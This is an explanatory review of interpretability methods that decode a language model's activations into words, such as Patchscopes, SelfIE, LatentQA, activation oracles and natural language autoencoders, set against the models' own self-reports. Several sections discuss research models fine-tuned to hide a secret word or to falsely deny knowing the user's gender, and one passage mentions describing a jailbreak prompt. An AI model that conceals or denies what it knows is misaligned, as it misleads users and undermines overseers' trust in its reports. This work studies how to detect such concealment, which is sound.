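# Activation decoders and a language model's own self-reports

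## What is being compared, and what would each result show?

An activation decoder is a language model that takes in another language model's internal numbers and describes them in words. Researchers have built such decoders since about 2024 because people can't read these numbers directly, and because the obvious alternative, asking the model about itself, gives answers that may be unreliable. Both methods produce plain-English descriptions of the same model, but the descriptions can disagree, and it is not obvious what a disagreement shows about the model.

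In a simple example, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each model gives hints about one secret word but never states it. The training conversations contain hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so a model can produce consistent hints only if it has worked out the word and represents it internally. A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added refusals to the training. When a user demands the word, the model now apologizes and offers a clue, openly admitting that it has a word.

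Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put such demands to these models ("This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?") and recorded the models' internal numbers during the exchange. They then gave the numbers to a second language model, which they had trained to answer questions about such numbers, and asked it, "What is the secret word in this text?" In the paper's opening example, the second model correctly answers "tree", but it does not always get the word right.

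The Taboo model's refusal to reveal its word does not show whether it could have done so, since a model can refuse even when it has the word ready. The follow-up also includes models that answer every question as though the user were a woman (or a man) but deny having any information about the user's gender. Their denial is false, whereas the Taboo model only withholds its word. In both cases, the second model's correct answer does not settle what the first model could have said in response to a better question. The first model may have been able to state the information but been trained not to. The information may have been present in a form that the first model never turns into words. Or the second model may have worked out most of the answer itself.

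### The parts of the comparison

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns every token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in the models at issue. From the vector that comes out at the last position it computes a probability for every possible next token. One trip through the stack is a forward pass, and the vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, write what a layer does as a sum:

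hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l. Attn is the attention module, which brings in information from other token positions. MLP is a block that transforms each position separately, and its input is h′ₗ, the vector after the attention output has been added. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Information added by an early layer can therefore still be present many layers later, where an outside tool can read it, whether or not any layer in between used it.

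Researchers can also interfere with a forward pass. Patching copies an activation from one pass into a chosen position and layer of another, and that is how a decoder gets its material: its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the activations go in at those positions. Details vary. Karvonen and colleagues do not overwrite what stands at the placeholder. They add the new vector v to the vector h already there, after scaling v to the same length:

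h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Injection means adding a chosen vector to the activations of the model under study while it runs, so the experimenter knows which state is present before asking about it.

Two further tools involve training. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of one property. It multiplies an activation by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to predict a label. An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a much larger weight matrix.

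The target model is the model whose activations someone wants described. Its native self-report is what the unmodified target outputs about itself when asked an ordinary text question, with no activation inserted and no training to report. "Unmodified" means unchanged from the model under study, so the Taboo model's refusal is a native self-report even though fine-tuning produced it. The decoder is the language model that receives the activations and writes the description, whether or not it was trained to do so. Some papers call it a verbalizer.

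A trained decoder is usually a copy of the target model with some further training. With open models, Karvonen and colleagues even use one set of weights for both during training. They switch an adapter off to produce the activations and on to interpret them. If a decoder is the target plus an adapter, it is fair to ask which of the two provides the ability to interpret activations.

The two kinds of report also differ in timing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns decoders trained to produce descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. It compares such a decoder with a human subject who talks while working on a problem, and points out that the decoder interprets an activation the target model has already produced. The decoder's description is primarily evidence of how the decoder interprets a vector.

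### Present in the activations, or sayable by the model

If a linear probe can tell from a Taboo model's activations which word the model holds, the information is in the activations, but the model may still be unable to say the word. A researcher trains the probe from outside, using the right answers, so its accuracy shows only that a classifier can extract the word from the activations. For the model to say the word in response to a question, its remaining layers have to pick up the information, carry it by attention to the position where the reply is being generated, and raise the probability of the right token. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can contain leftovers of earlier processing that later computation never uses. A probe can read these leftovers as easily as information the model does use.

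The inference fails in the other direction too. A model may answer correctly about something that was absent from its activations at the moment of interest, because it can retrieve the fact from its weights when asked. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a secret-word model can similarly refuse to give its word without representing the word during the refusal. Failing to decode the word from those activations therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

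An experiment can test these claims separately for the same state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injects a vector associated with pain into a model while it works on a neutral task, then asks the model what changed. A linear probe tests whether the information is present where the report begins, and an adapter trained to make such reports tests whether training can connect that information to words.

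The injected vector also alters the text that the model writes, so the model could reread its own odd answer and infer the cause. Ferrara therefore repeats the questions with the altered transcript in place but the vector removed, and credits the state only with results beyond what this text-only version achieves. The control for the adapter is stricter because its training transcripts have the same wording whatever the injected state, so only the activations can reveal the label.

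Such controls aim to isolate privileged information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from philosophy, where knowledge of an agent's state is privileged if others cannot observe that state directly. For language models, the paper defines it as information that can be obtained by inspecting a model's internals but not through black-box access, such as prompting. In the paper's example, a target model processes a text about someone called Alice, and the decoder must name Alice's country of origin. If the target has learned the country and its activations encode it, a decoder that reads it from them conveys privileged information. But the decoder may recover only the input text, including Alice's name, and answer from its own knowledge of her. This is text inversion, and the experimenter already has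 the text it recovers.

How privileged a fact is depends on what the outside observer may do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes, about a different experiment, that information can be out of reach for an observer limited to a single context but within reach of one who may sample the model's choices repeatedly. Similarly, the secret word is privileged relative to a single exchange, where a refusal to reveal it gives nothing away, but hardly privileged over many exchanges, where a player can collect hints and make guesses.

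The privileged access hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues call it, is that a suitably prompted or trained model can access internal variables that its behaviour does not reliably reveal, and that this makes it a better interpreter of itself than others are. Some writers make such an advantage part of the definition of introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports an argument for this view, according to which a causal link from a state to the model's report of it is not enough for introspection.

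### Four explanations of a decoder's success

A decoder may correctly describe a state that the target model could have reported itself if asked the right question. In that case, the unmodified target already has a causal path from the state to words, called an existing route, which the question would use.

The target may also lack any such route but already be able to put a vector into words when someone supplies it as input, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. We have good reason to expect this ability when the decoder and target are copies of one model, because they share a representational space. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that this shared space is enough to account for models explaining their own internals better than other models can, without introspection.

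Training may instead have created the path from the target model's activations to words, which makes it a built route. This path can be in a separate decoder, or in the target itself if researchers train it to report. Success then shows that the information was there to learn from, much as a probe's success would, but is only weak evidence of what the target could put into words before that training.

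Finally, the decoder may answer correctly without having read the state in question. Text inversion is the most obvious way this can happen. *Activation Oracles*, the AI company Anthropic's own account of the decoder that names the secret words, describes a subtler one. The target may represent several details about a user without combining them, and a decoder trained on questions about users may combine them itself and answer that the user is Irish. The decoder would then have read activations but reported a belief that the target never had.

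Each explanation predicts different results for four observations: how well an untrained decoder performs, how much training a decoder needs to perform well, how well it generalizes to states absent from its training, and what the target model answers when asked directly.

| Explanation | Untrained decoding | Training needed | States never trained on | The model's plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
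| Existing route | Usually works | Little or none | Broad transfer | Correct, if the question fits and no training blocks the reply |
| Existing interpretive ability | Works, given a suitable prompt | Little, mostly to learn the input format | Broad transfer | Wrong or at chance, because nothing supplies the vector |
| Built route | Fails | Much, with accuracy rising as examples accumulate | Weak, and best near the trained states | Wrong or at chance before the training |
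| Right answer without reading the state | May work | Varies; training improves the guessing | Good where the text suffices, poor elsewhere | Often right, and no better than another model's answer from the same text |

These are tendencies, and no single observation decides the matter. The plain answer is the main way to tell an existing route from an existing interpretive ability, but it is also the easiest observation to spoil. The Taboo model could have an intact route to its secret word and still refuse to say it. Researchers therefore try other openings, such as writing the first words of the reply themselves ("My secret is") and letting the model continue. If the model reliably produces the right word, it has a way of saying it, but a failure may mean that the opening was the wrong one.

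Untrained decoding has a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues note that inserting a vector from elsewhere into a prompt can push a model outside the range of activations it normally processes. A failure may therefore reflect the unfamiliar format rather than a lack of ability, in which case a short course of training would bring out an ability the model already has. Decoders commonly start as a copy of their target model, and Barez and colleagues interpret fine-tuning them as refining a latent capability rather than creating one from scratch.

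Nobody has established how short the training must be for this interpretation to hold. The content of the training probably matters more than its length. A decoder that improves on one kind of state after training on quite different kinds has presumably learned the format, while one that improves only after seeing labelled examples of that kind of state may have learned the mapping itself.

A decoder could answer without reading the state under almost any result from untrained decoding and after almost any amount of training, so detecting such answers requires separate controls. One is to give a model the input text instead of the activations and see whether it does worse. Another is to ask about facts that the target has learned and the decoder has not. The explanations apply to single answers more than to whole decoders, since one decoder may read the state for one question and guess at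 the next.

The secret-word result holds up well under these controls. The demand for the word contains no hints, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoder on the original model, before it was taught any secret word, so the decoder could get "tree" from the text or its own knowledge only by luck. However, narrow fine-tuning can leave a mark on a model's activations whatever the model is doing, and a decoder might pick up that mark instead of anything the model uses to choose its hints. Cywiński and colleagues mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data to keep such marks small. It is still unclear whether the model itself could access the word, and its refusal to reveal it doesn't settle this, because the refusal comes from training.

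## How do Patchscopes and SelfIE put an activation into words without training?

The simplest decoder is the target model itself, with its weights unchanged. A researcher patches an activation into a second pass of the model, on a prompt for a description, and the model generates the description. Two groups developed this idea at about the same time. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for such transfers, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) presents one method for producing long free-text descriptions.

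### The Patchscopes scheme

Four choices pick out the vector to explain: a prompt S, a token position i in it, a model M and a layer l. Five more determine what happens to the vector: a second prompt T, a position i∗, a model M∗, a layer l∗ and a mapping f. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the first group the source and the second the target. Their "target model" M∗ is therefore the decoder, and the model under study is M. To avoid confusion, T and l∗ are here the receiving prompt and the receiving layer. The procedure has four steps:

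1. Run M on S and record the vector h at position i and layer l.
2. Apply f to it. If M and M∗ are the same model, f usually leaves the vector as it is.
3. Run M∗ on T as far as layer l∗.
4. Overwrite the vector at position i∗ with f(h), run the remaining layers, and let the model continue the text.

In symbols, step 4 is:

h̄(i∗, l∗) ← f(h(i, l))

Nothing else from S reaches the second pass, so any detail about S in the output either came through this one vector or was guessed. However, the layers after the insertion can add knowledge, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that a correct output doesn't guarantee that the vector contained everything in the output. Suppose the vector represents the United States and the receiving prompt is "The largest city in x". The vector may supply only the country, and the later layers may then add the answer, "New York City".

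The logit lens, an older method that a blogger known as nostalgebraist published in 2020, is a special case of this scheme. It treats a vector from a middle layer as though it had come out of the last one, and converts it directly into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(W_U · h)

The model normally applies the matrix W_U to its final vector to score each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the Patchscopes scheme, decoding a vector this way means setting l∗ to the last layer and leaving the vector unchanged. Since no layers remain to combine the vector with the receiving prompt, the prompt doesn't affect the result. A later variant, the tuned lens, trains f to translate middle-layer vectors into last-layer ones.

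Inserting the vector earlier leaves the model some layers to interpret it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this with a receiving prompt made of repeated tokens ("tok₁ → tok₁; tok₂ → tok₂; ..."), which encourages the model to repeat whatever the vector stands for. They inserted each vector at the layer it came from and checked how often the top token matched the model's real next token. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using the model's own unchanged layers gave more matches from layer 10 upwards than either the logit lens or the tuned lens, which uses a mapping trained for the purpose.

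### From "Wales" to Diana

Getting a description requires a different receiving prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied how Vicuna 13B, a chat model, identifies who or what a name refers to. Their prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with an "x". The vector replaces the x, and the model continues the pattern by describing whatever the vector represents.

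In one example, S is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the vector comes from the last token, at "Wales". With the vector from layer 1 or 2, the model writes "Country in the United Kingdom", and at layer 3 it still describes a country. At layer 4 it describes a title held by queens, and at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It first names Diana at layer 6, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. By then, attention has carried information from the earlier words of the name to the last position. A linear probe could hardly have revealed this sequence, because someone would have had to include "Wales" and "a queen's title" among its possible answers beforehand.

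The researchers repeated this with 400 names, half very well known and half obscure, and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. The match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and it was worse for obscure names than for popular ones. Some outputs suggest that the decline happens because the model starts describing the x, rather than because it loses track of the person in later layers. For "Paris Hilton", the model describes a type of pasta at layer 1, then the hotel chain, and at layers 5 and 6 the socialite. At layer 7 it writes "Placeholder for a variable or concept", which describes the x. A vector inserted at layer 7 leaves the original x in place in the layers below, where each newly generated word can still draw on it.

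Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their untrained method with linear probes on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The task was to recover a fact about a subject, such as a company's chief executive, from the vector at the subject's last token. Across twelve kinds of fact and 1,453 examples, the untrained method was significantly more accurate on six and clearly worse on one. For chief executives it scored 48% against the probe's 5%. But six of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which gave the probes very little to learn from, and a probe can't name an executive who is missing from its training data. The result is therefore better evidence that the untrained method is useful when labels are scarce than that it extracts information better in general.

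### The SelfIE recipe

Chat models can summarize a passage that appears in their prompt. Chen and colleagues replace the passage with an activation. In their standard interpretation prompt, the user's message is one placeholder token repeated five times, followed by the beginning of the model's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They overwrite all five placeholders with the activation at layer 3, and do so again for every new word the model generates. The model completes the reply, which can run to whole sentences.

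The activation is inserted at layer 3 even if it comes from layer 40 or 60. Chen and colleagues suggest that this works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, which would give vectors from different layers roughly the same format.

Once the model has begun a sentence, it tends to carry on whether or not the activation supports the rest. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have contained only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word t a relevancy score:

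score(t) = P(t | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(t | prompt, earlier words)

The score is high if the word becomes much more likely with the activation in place. A high score shows that the word depends on the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. This limitation matters for the paper's more striking examples, because nobody has an independent record of what the model represented in them. One example is a description of a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's safety training) in which exclamation marks create a sense of urgency.

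Chen and colleagues also tested the method on text-based games, where the correct answers are known. Each game text describes a series of actions that leave an object in one of two possible states. They took the activation at the object's last mention in LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, inserted it into an interpretation prompt that offered both states, and asked the model to choose. On 3,400 texts it chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, with better results for activations from later layers. Random choice would score 50%, so at the lower end the method recovered little information about the object's state. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

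Smaller models in the same family did worse, apparently because they more often failed to follow the instruction to choose one of the two states. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to do so in 27% of its answers, compared with 4% for the largest model. When Chen and colleagues left out such answers, the small models were about as accurate as the largest one.

### Scale, layer and wording

An untrained decoder can be very sensitive to the length of the vector it is given. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the method to directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They multiplied each direction by a chosen scale and inserted it in place of X in the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" When the scale was too low, the model gave contradictory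 meanings, and when it was too high, the model gave definitions that would fit almost any word, such as that people use it to refer to a particular thing.

The errors are hard to notice because the text stays fluent. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a direction that appears to stand for event-handling code. The untrained model described it as a small hill at scale 1, a device that detects and reports events at scale 2, and a formal meeting at scale 3. Only the second description is close, and a user who doesn't already know the answer has no obvious way to pick it out.

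Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for ways to identify a good scale without already knowing the correct explanation. They measured how closely the model's internal state at the end of the prompt resembles the inserted direction, and how certain the model is about the first word of its explanation. Combining the two measures helped, but some failures still scored well. Even so, when the researchers checked 100 cases in which the model's explanations disagreed with labels that GPT-3.5 had written from example texts, neither was clearly more accurate. Under a strict comparison, only the explanation was right in 20 cases and only the label in 21.

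These directions have no natural length, unlike an activation copied from a forward pass. But copying the whole activation doesn't remove the problem, because a length that is normal at layer 40 may not be normal at layer 3.

Results also depend on which layer the activation is taken from and which layer it is inserted into. In the game experiment, inserting the activation before layer 20 generally worked better, probably because a later insertion leaves too few layers to carry the information to the position where the model writes its answer. The best source layer can also differ between models. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, got the best Patchscopes results from layer 21 of one model and layer 4 of another.

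The wording of the receiving prompt affects which aspect of a vector the model describes. One of Kharlapenko and colleagues' directions is active on words that start with "Char". Asked for its meaning, the model produced definitions that seem to belong to "charity" and "charming", which don't reveal the pattern. A prompt that asked the model to repeat X four times worked better. Parts of the prompt can also show up in the answer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies a Patchscope to the average difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned to express fondness for cats, the most likely token was the arrow used in the receiving prompt, at 95%, while "Cat" was fifth, at 0.3%. The researchers had already used a language model to tune the scale, and they combined several prompts to make the results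 more robust.

### One correct answer among many

Since the best receiving layer varies, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried all of them in their test of factual recall. They counted Patchscopes as correct on an example if the answer appeared in the first 20 tokens of the output from any receiving layer, whereas the linear probe made only one prediction per example.

If each output has a probability p of containing the right answer by luck, and the n outputs are independent, the probability of at least one lucky hit is:

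1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 32 layers and a 1% chance per output, this comes to about 28%. Neighbouring layers often give similar outputs, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still be large when there are few plausible answers.

Li and colleagues found signs of it. On questions about which sport an athlete plays, Patchscopes scored 0.73 with the any-layer rule, averaged over source layers 1 to 15. It scored 0.16 when they took the vector from layer 15 alone and inserted it at a single layer. For countries' currencies, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.11. The change of source layers may explain part of the drop, although middle layers usually decode fairly well. They also taught a model randomly assigned facts about invented people. Patchscopes failed on most of them but got 24% of favourite sports and 27% of favourite board games right. Both categories have few likely answers, so they suspect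 these were lucky guesses. To check, they let a model guess as many times as Patchscopes could, without giving it any activations.

Pepper and colleagues found that untrained SelfIE can often recover an unstated fact from a model's activations, but that very few of its outputs contain it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as where the author of *The Republic* was born, which the model answers with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They then tested whether SelfIE could produce the missing name from the activations. With ten attempts at every layer and token, it did so at least once for 56% of 500 questions. But even on questions where both it and a trained version succeeded, only 0.38% of untrained SelfIE's outputs contained the name. The low rate is partly expected, because many of the activations come from points before the model could have identified the author. Still, a user who looked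 at only a few outputs would almost certainly have missed the name.

The any-layer rule is a reasonable way to test whether some setting can bring out a piece of information, as long as the comparison method gets the same number of guesses. It is little help in judging how far to trust a single description.

### Why success points to an ability but not to a route

Because the researcher changes no weights, a correct description can't come from training the model to decode activations. The researcher does choose a scale, a layer and a prompt, perhaps after seeing which ones work, but a handful of settings can't store descriptions of hundreds of different people and places. (Patching between different models usually does require a trained mapping, f.) If Vicuna describes Diana when it receives one vector and Queen Victoria when it receives another, the unmodified model must be able to put such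 vectors into words. Success without training is therefore evidence of at least an existing ability to interpret activations, provided that the description depends on the vector. Many benchmark results don't show that it does, because a model that sees only the input text often does at least as well as Patchscopes.

During an ordinary forward pass, information moves up through the layers and on to later positions, but never back down. What the model computes at layer 40 can affect later positions only from layer 41 onwards. SelfIE takes the activation from layer 40 and inserts it at layer 3, so nearly the whole model can interpret it. On its own, the model can return information to the first layer only by generating a word and taking it as input, which loses the rest of the information in the vector.

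Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Vicuna 13B on 46 two-step questions whose steps it could answer separately, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. The model was right 20% of the time when asked the whole question in the ordinary way. Accuracy rose to 50% when the researchers took the vector from the end of the phrase that describes the company and inserted it after "The current CEO of". This figure is generous, because they counted a question as correct if any combination of source and receiving layer worked, which allows 1,600 attempts per question in a 40-layer model. But the transfers tended to work better when the vector went in at the layer it came from or an earlier one. A plausible explanation is that the model often identifies the company too late for the layers that would look up its chief executive. In those cases the model can interpret the vector and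 has the knowledge it needs, but the experimenter has to connect the two steps.

Decoding an activation without training doesn't rule out that the model could already report the same information by itself, either. In the factual-recall test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J also produced when they prompted it in ordinary text, so the model could state all of them without a patched vector. To find out whether the model can report some other state without patching, a researcher has to ask it.

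When Patchscopes or SelfIE fails to decode an activation, the result is harder to interpret than a success. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a decoder received the activation from the last token of a short text and had to answer questions about the text's gist and details. With Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1 and SelfIE 0.12, while a trained decoder scored 0.48. The trained decoder's score suggests that the activations contained much of the information. The untrained model may have lacked the ability to interpret it, or the unfamiliar input may only have disrupted the model's processing.

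*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) favours the first explanation, at least in part. It concludes that models don't always have the ability to explain their internal features and must acquire it, because a small amount of fine-tuning clearly beats untrained methods. But Pepper and colleagues made the descriptions much more accurate by keeping the model's own weights frozen and training a small adapter that only rescales and shifts the vector. This suggests that the unfamiliar input is at least sometimes the obstacle.

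## How are decoders trained to describe activations?

To train a decoder, researchers need many activations, each paired with a correct statement about it. Anyone with access to the target model can record activations by running it on text, but correct statements are harder to get because nobody knows in advance what a given vector represents. Researchers therefore start with something they know, usually a fact about the text the target model was processing, and treat it as a fact about the activation.

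The main training methods, in order of appearance, are LatentQA, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. They differ in what they optimize and in where the correct statements come from.

### Answers taken from a hidden instruction

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026; first version December 2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. They found that most prompts don't make a model behave distinctively. A model asked for the colour of the sky replies in its usual style, which leaves little to ask about. So they put an instruction (the "control") before the user's message (the "stimulus"). In one example, the control tells the model to imagine it is a pirate, and the model answers the question about the sky with "It be blue, matey". The decoder is trained to answer the question "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate".

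The target runs on this conversation, and the researchers record activations from a middle layer, layer 15 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They insert these at layer 0 of the decoder in place of a row of placeholder tokens, typically about 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The decoder is a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter. Training adjusts the adapter to minimize

L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | activations, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

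where a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the right answer. The loss is low when the decoder gives each of them a high probability. This is the usual loss for fine-tuning a language model, except that part of the prompt now consists of vectors from another forward pass. Barez and colleagues see this training as a remedy for the unfamiliar input that troubles untrained methods.

If the decoder received the activations at the control's tokens, it could pick out the word "pirate". In many examples, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only the activations from the stimulus, or from the stimulus and the reply. The decoder can still do the task because attention has already carried information about the control forward to these later positions. Decoders trained on a more naive version of the data often failed to generalize.

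Some questions are about the instruction itself and others are about its implications. In one conversation, the control is an instruction to show a touch of "triumphant hubris", and the user then admits to hesitating over ambitious goals. The decoder is given only the activations on the user's message and has to describe how the model would talk about past difficulties. The right answer is that the model would recount them with an air of superiority and ease.

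OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of this material. It produced the controls from a few handwritten seeds, expanded them into conversations, and wrote the questions and answers. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 8,703 about information given in the context, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas. o1-preview also wrote the assistant's replies, because it followed the controls more reliably than the target model did. This makes the labels more accurate as descriptions of the conversation but ties them less closely to the target's own behavior. For example, the correct answer is still "Like a pirate" even if Llama would have ignored the instruction to be a pirate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for what the activations contain, and that the decoder's descriptions may therefore be made up.

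The decoder learned to answer kinds of questions that were absent from its training. On six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, it averaged 70%, compared with 32% for untrained Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. But text inversion could explain some of these answers, since the activations came from a phrase containing the subject's name.

Model size made a large difference in another test, where the decoder had to identify which of 25 well-known figures the target was pretending to be. None of these figures appeared in the training data. Accuracy was 30% with models of 1 billion parameters, 96% with 3 billion and 100% with 8 billion. Because the target and the decoder increased in size together, we can't tell whether larger models represent a persona more clearly or are better at interpreting the representation.

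The choice of layers mattered less than one might expect. Of the 25 combinations that Pan and colleagues tried, reading from layer 15 and writing to layer 0 gave the best score on held-out questions, 1.013 (lower is better). Reading from layer 0 instead, where activations contain little beyond the tokens themselves, gave 1.165. The size of that gap is hard to judge without the score of a decoder that receives no activations, since some of what the decoder learns is surely just how answers in this dataset tend to be phrased.

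### A million examples, mostly from ordinary text

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a decoder that could handle questions very unlike its training data. They trained their activation oracles on 64,000 examples kept from the LatentQA conversations and on two much larger sources, for a total of about a million examples, or 65 million tokens.

One addition to the training data is a set of 336,000 yes-or-no questions made from seven public classification datasets. For example, the target model processes "The city of Paris is in Italy", and the decoder has to say whether the statement is true. Other questions ask about the sentiment of a film review, the tense of a sentence, or whether one sentence is consistent with another. The right answers come from the datasets. If a dataset contains only correct labels, the researchers replace the label with a wrong one half the time, so the right answer becomes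 "No".

The other addition is context prediction, with 600,000 examples. The target processes a passage from the web or a collection of chat logs. The decoder receives one activation or several consecutive ones and has to produce the tokens that came just before or just after. The passage itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label the examples, and the supply is practically unlimited. Anthropic compares this task's role to that of pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model.

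In half of the context-prediction examples, the decoder has to reproduce text that came before the activations. This is text inversion, so the decoder gets direct practice in a skill that makes some of its later successes hard to interpret. In two thirds of the classification examples, Karvonen and colleagues gave the decoder only a single activation, because many of the questions can be answered by text inversion when it receives the full sequence.

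The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target. The decoder's prompt names the layer ("Layer 18:"), followed by the placeholders and the question. After the decoder's second layer, the researchers rescale each activation to the length of the vector at its placeholder and add it to that vector. If the two are roughly perpendicular, their sum is about √2 times as long as the original vector, whichever layer the activation came from. Rescaling removes the need to search for a good scale, as untrained decoding requires, but it also discards any information in the activation's length.

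Karvonen and colleagues had first tried overwriting the placeholder, as in LatentQA. During training, the vectors at the placeholder positions then grew enormously before they reached the point of insertion. They became 20 times longer with insertion after the first layer and 100,000 times longer with insertion after the second. Adding the activation instead fixed this. (The version for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 does overwrite the placeholder, and it trains all of the decoder's weights rather than an adapter.)

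The training takes little compute. For Qwen3-8B, it took 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and for Llama-3.3-70B, it took 90 chip-hours on the newer H200.

The oracle is trained only on activations from the original target model. It can therefore describe activations from fine-tuned versions, such as the Taboo models, only if fine-tuning has changed the activations so little that what the oracle learned from the original still applies.

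Karvonen and colleagues tested how the quantity and variety of training data affect oracles. They compared an untrained copy of the target with oracles trained on the conversations alone, on the conversations plus classification, and on the full mixture. The full mixture did best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and came within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Training on the conversations alone was enough to match earlier interpretability methods on the secret-keeping tests, but the results varied more with the learning rate.

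Each step in this comparison adds examples as well as variety. To separate the two, the researchers trained three oracles on Qwen3-8B:

- one on 400,000 examples from the conversations and classification;
- one on 400,000 examples from all three sources, 60% of them context prediction;
- one on the full million.

With the number of examples held equal, the oracle trained on context prediction did better on most tests. The oracle trained on the full million examples did best overall. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that both quantity and diversity help. The evidence for diversity is weaker, because the experiment added only one new kind of data, on one model, and the improvement may have come from context prediction being a good training task. They also tried adding a further kind of data, explanations of about 45,000 directions from sparse autoencoders, but the results were mixed and they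 left these out.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) examine the quality of the training data. They argue that activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA's questions in an easily retrievable form, so the decoder learns to guess or give vague answers. The questions also concern details of a prompt rather than the target's own reasoning. Context prediction on web text has a similar weakness, because a decoder can often predict what comes next from the preceding words without any information about what the target is computing.

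Their replacement starts from the target's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits this text in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on it. The right answer now depends on what the target went on to write.

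Bauer and colleagues trained all their oracles on 50 million tokens and scored them on a set of tests, adjusting for chance. Replacing the LatentQA questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. In a separate comparison, using the target's own reasoning instead of web text for context prediction raised it to 0.274. Combining both changes with activations from five neighbouring layers and a stronger injection raised the score to 0.435. Even so, they describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial, mainly because the answers became less vague.

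### Descriptions that a second model can turn back into vectors

Question-and-answer training works only where researchers can find out the right answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead score a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow channel, which here is a text of fewer than 500 tokens.

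The decoder, which they call the verbalizer, has the same architecture as the target. It receives one activation h, multiplied by a constant, in place of a token's embedding (the vector with which a token enters the model). A fixed prompt asks for a description and contains no specific question. A second model, the reconstructor, consists of the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the description. The researchers take its vector at the last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned constant, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two vectors:

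L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean of all the activations. The denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the mean, so a useless description gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

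Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.92, 0.38) for the first and (0.38, 0.92) for the second, the squared error for each is 0.08² + 0.38² ≈ 0.15. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

In practice the vectors are scaled to length 1 before the comparison, so the error depends only on the angle θ between them:

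‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The reward is the negative of this error. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that it ranges from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to −4 for a vector that points the opposite way, with −2 for a perpendicular vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the length of the reconstructed vector therefore does not affect the score.

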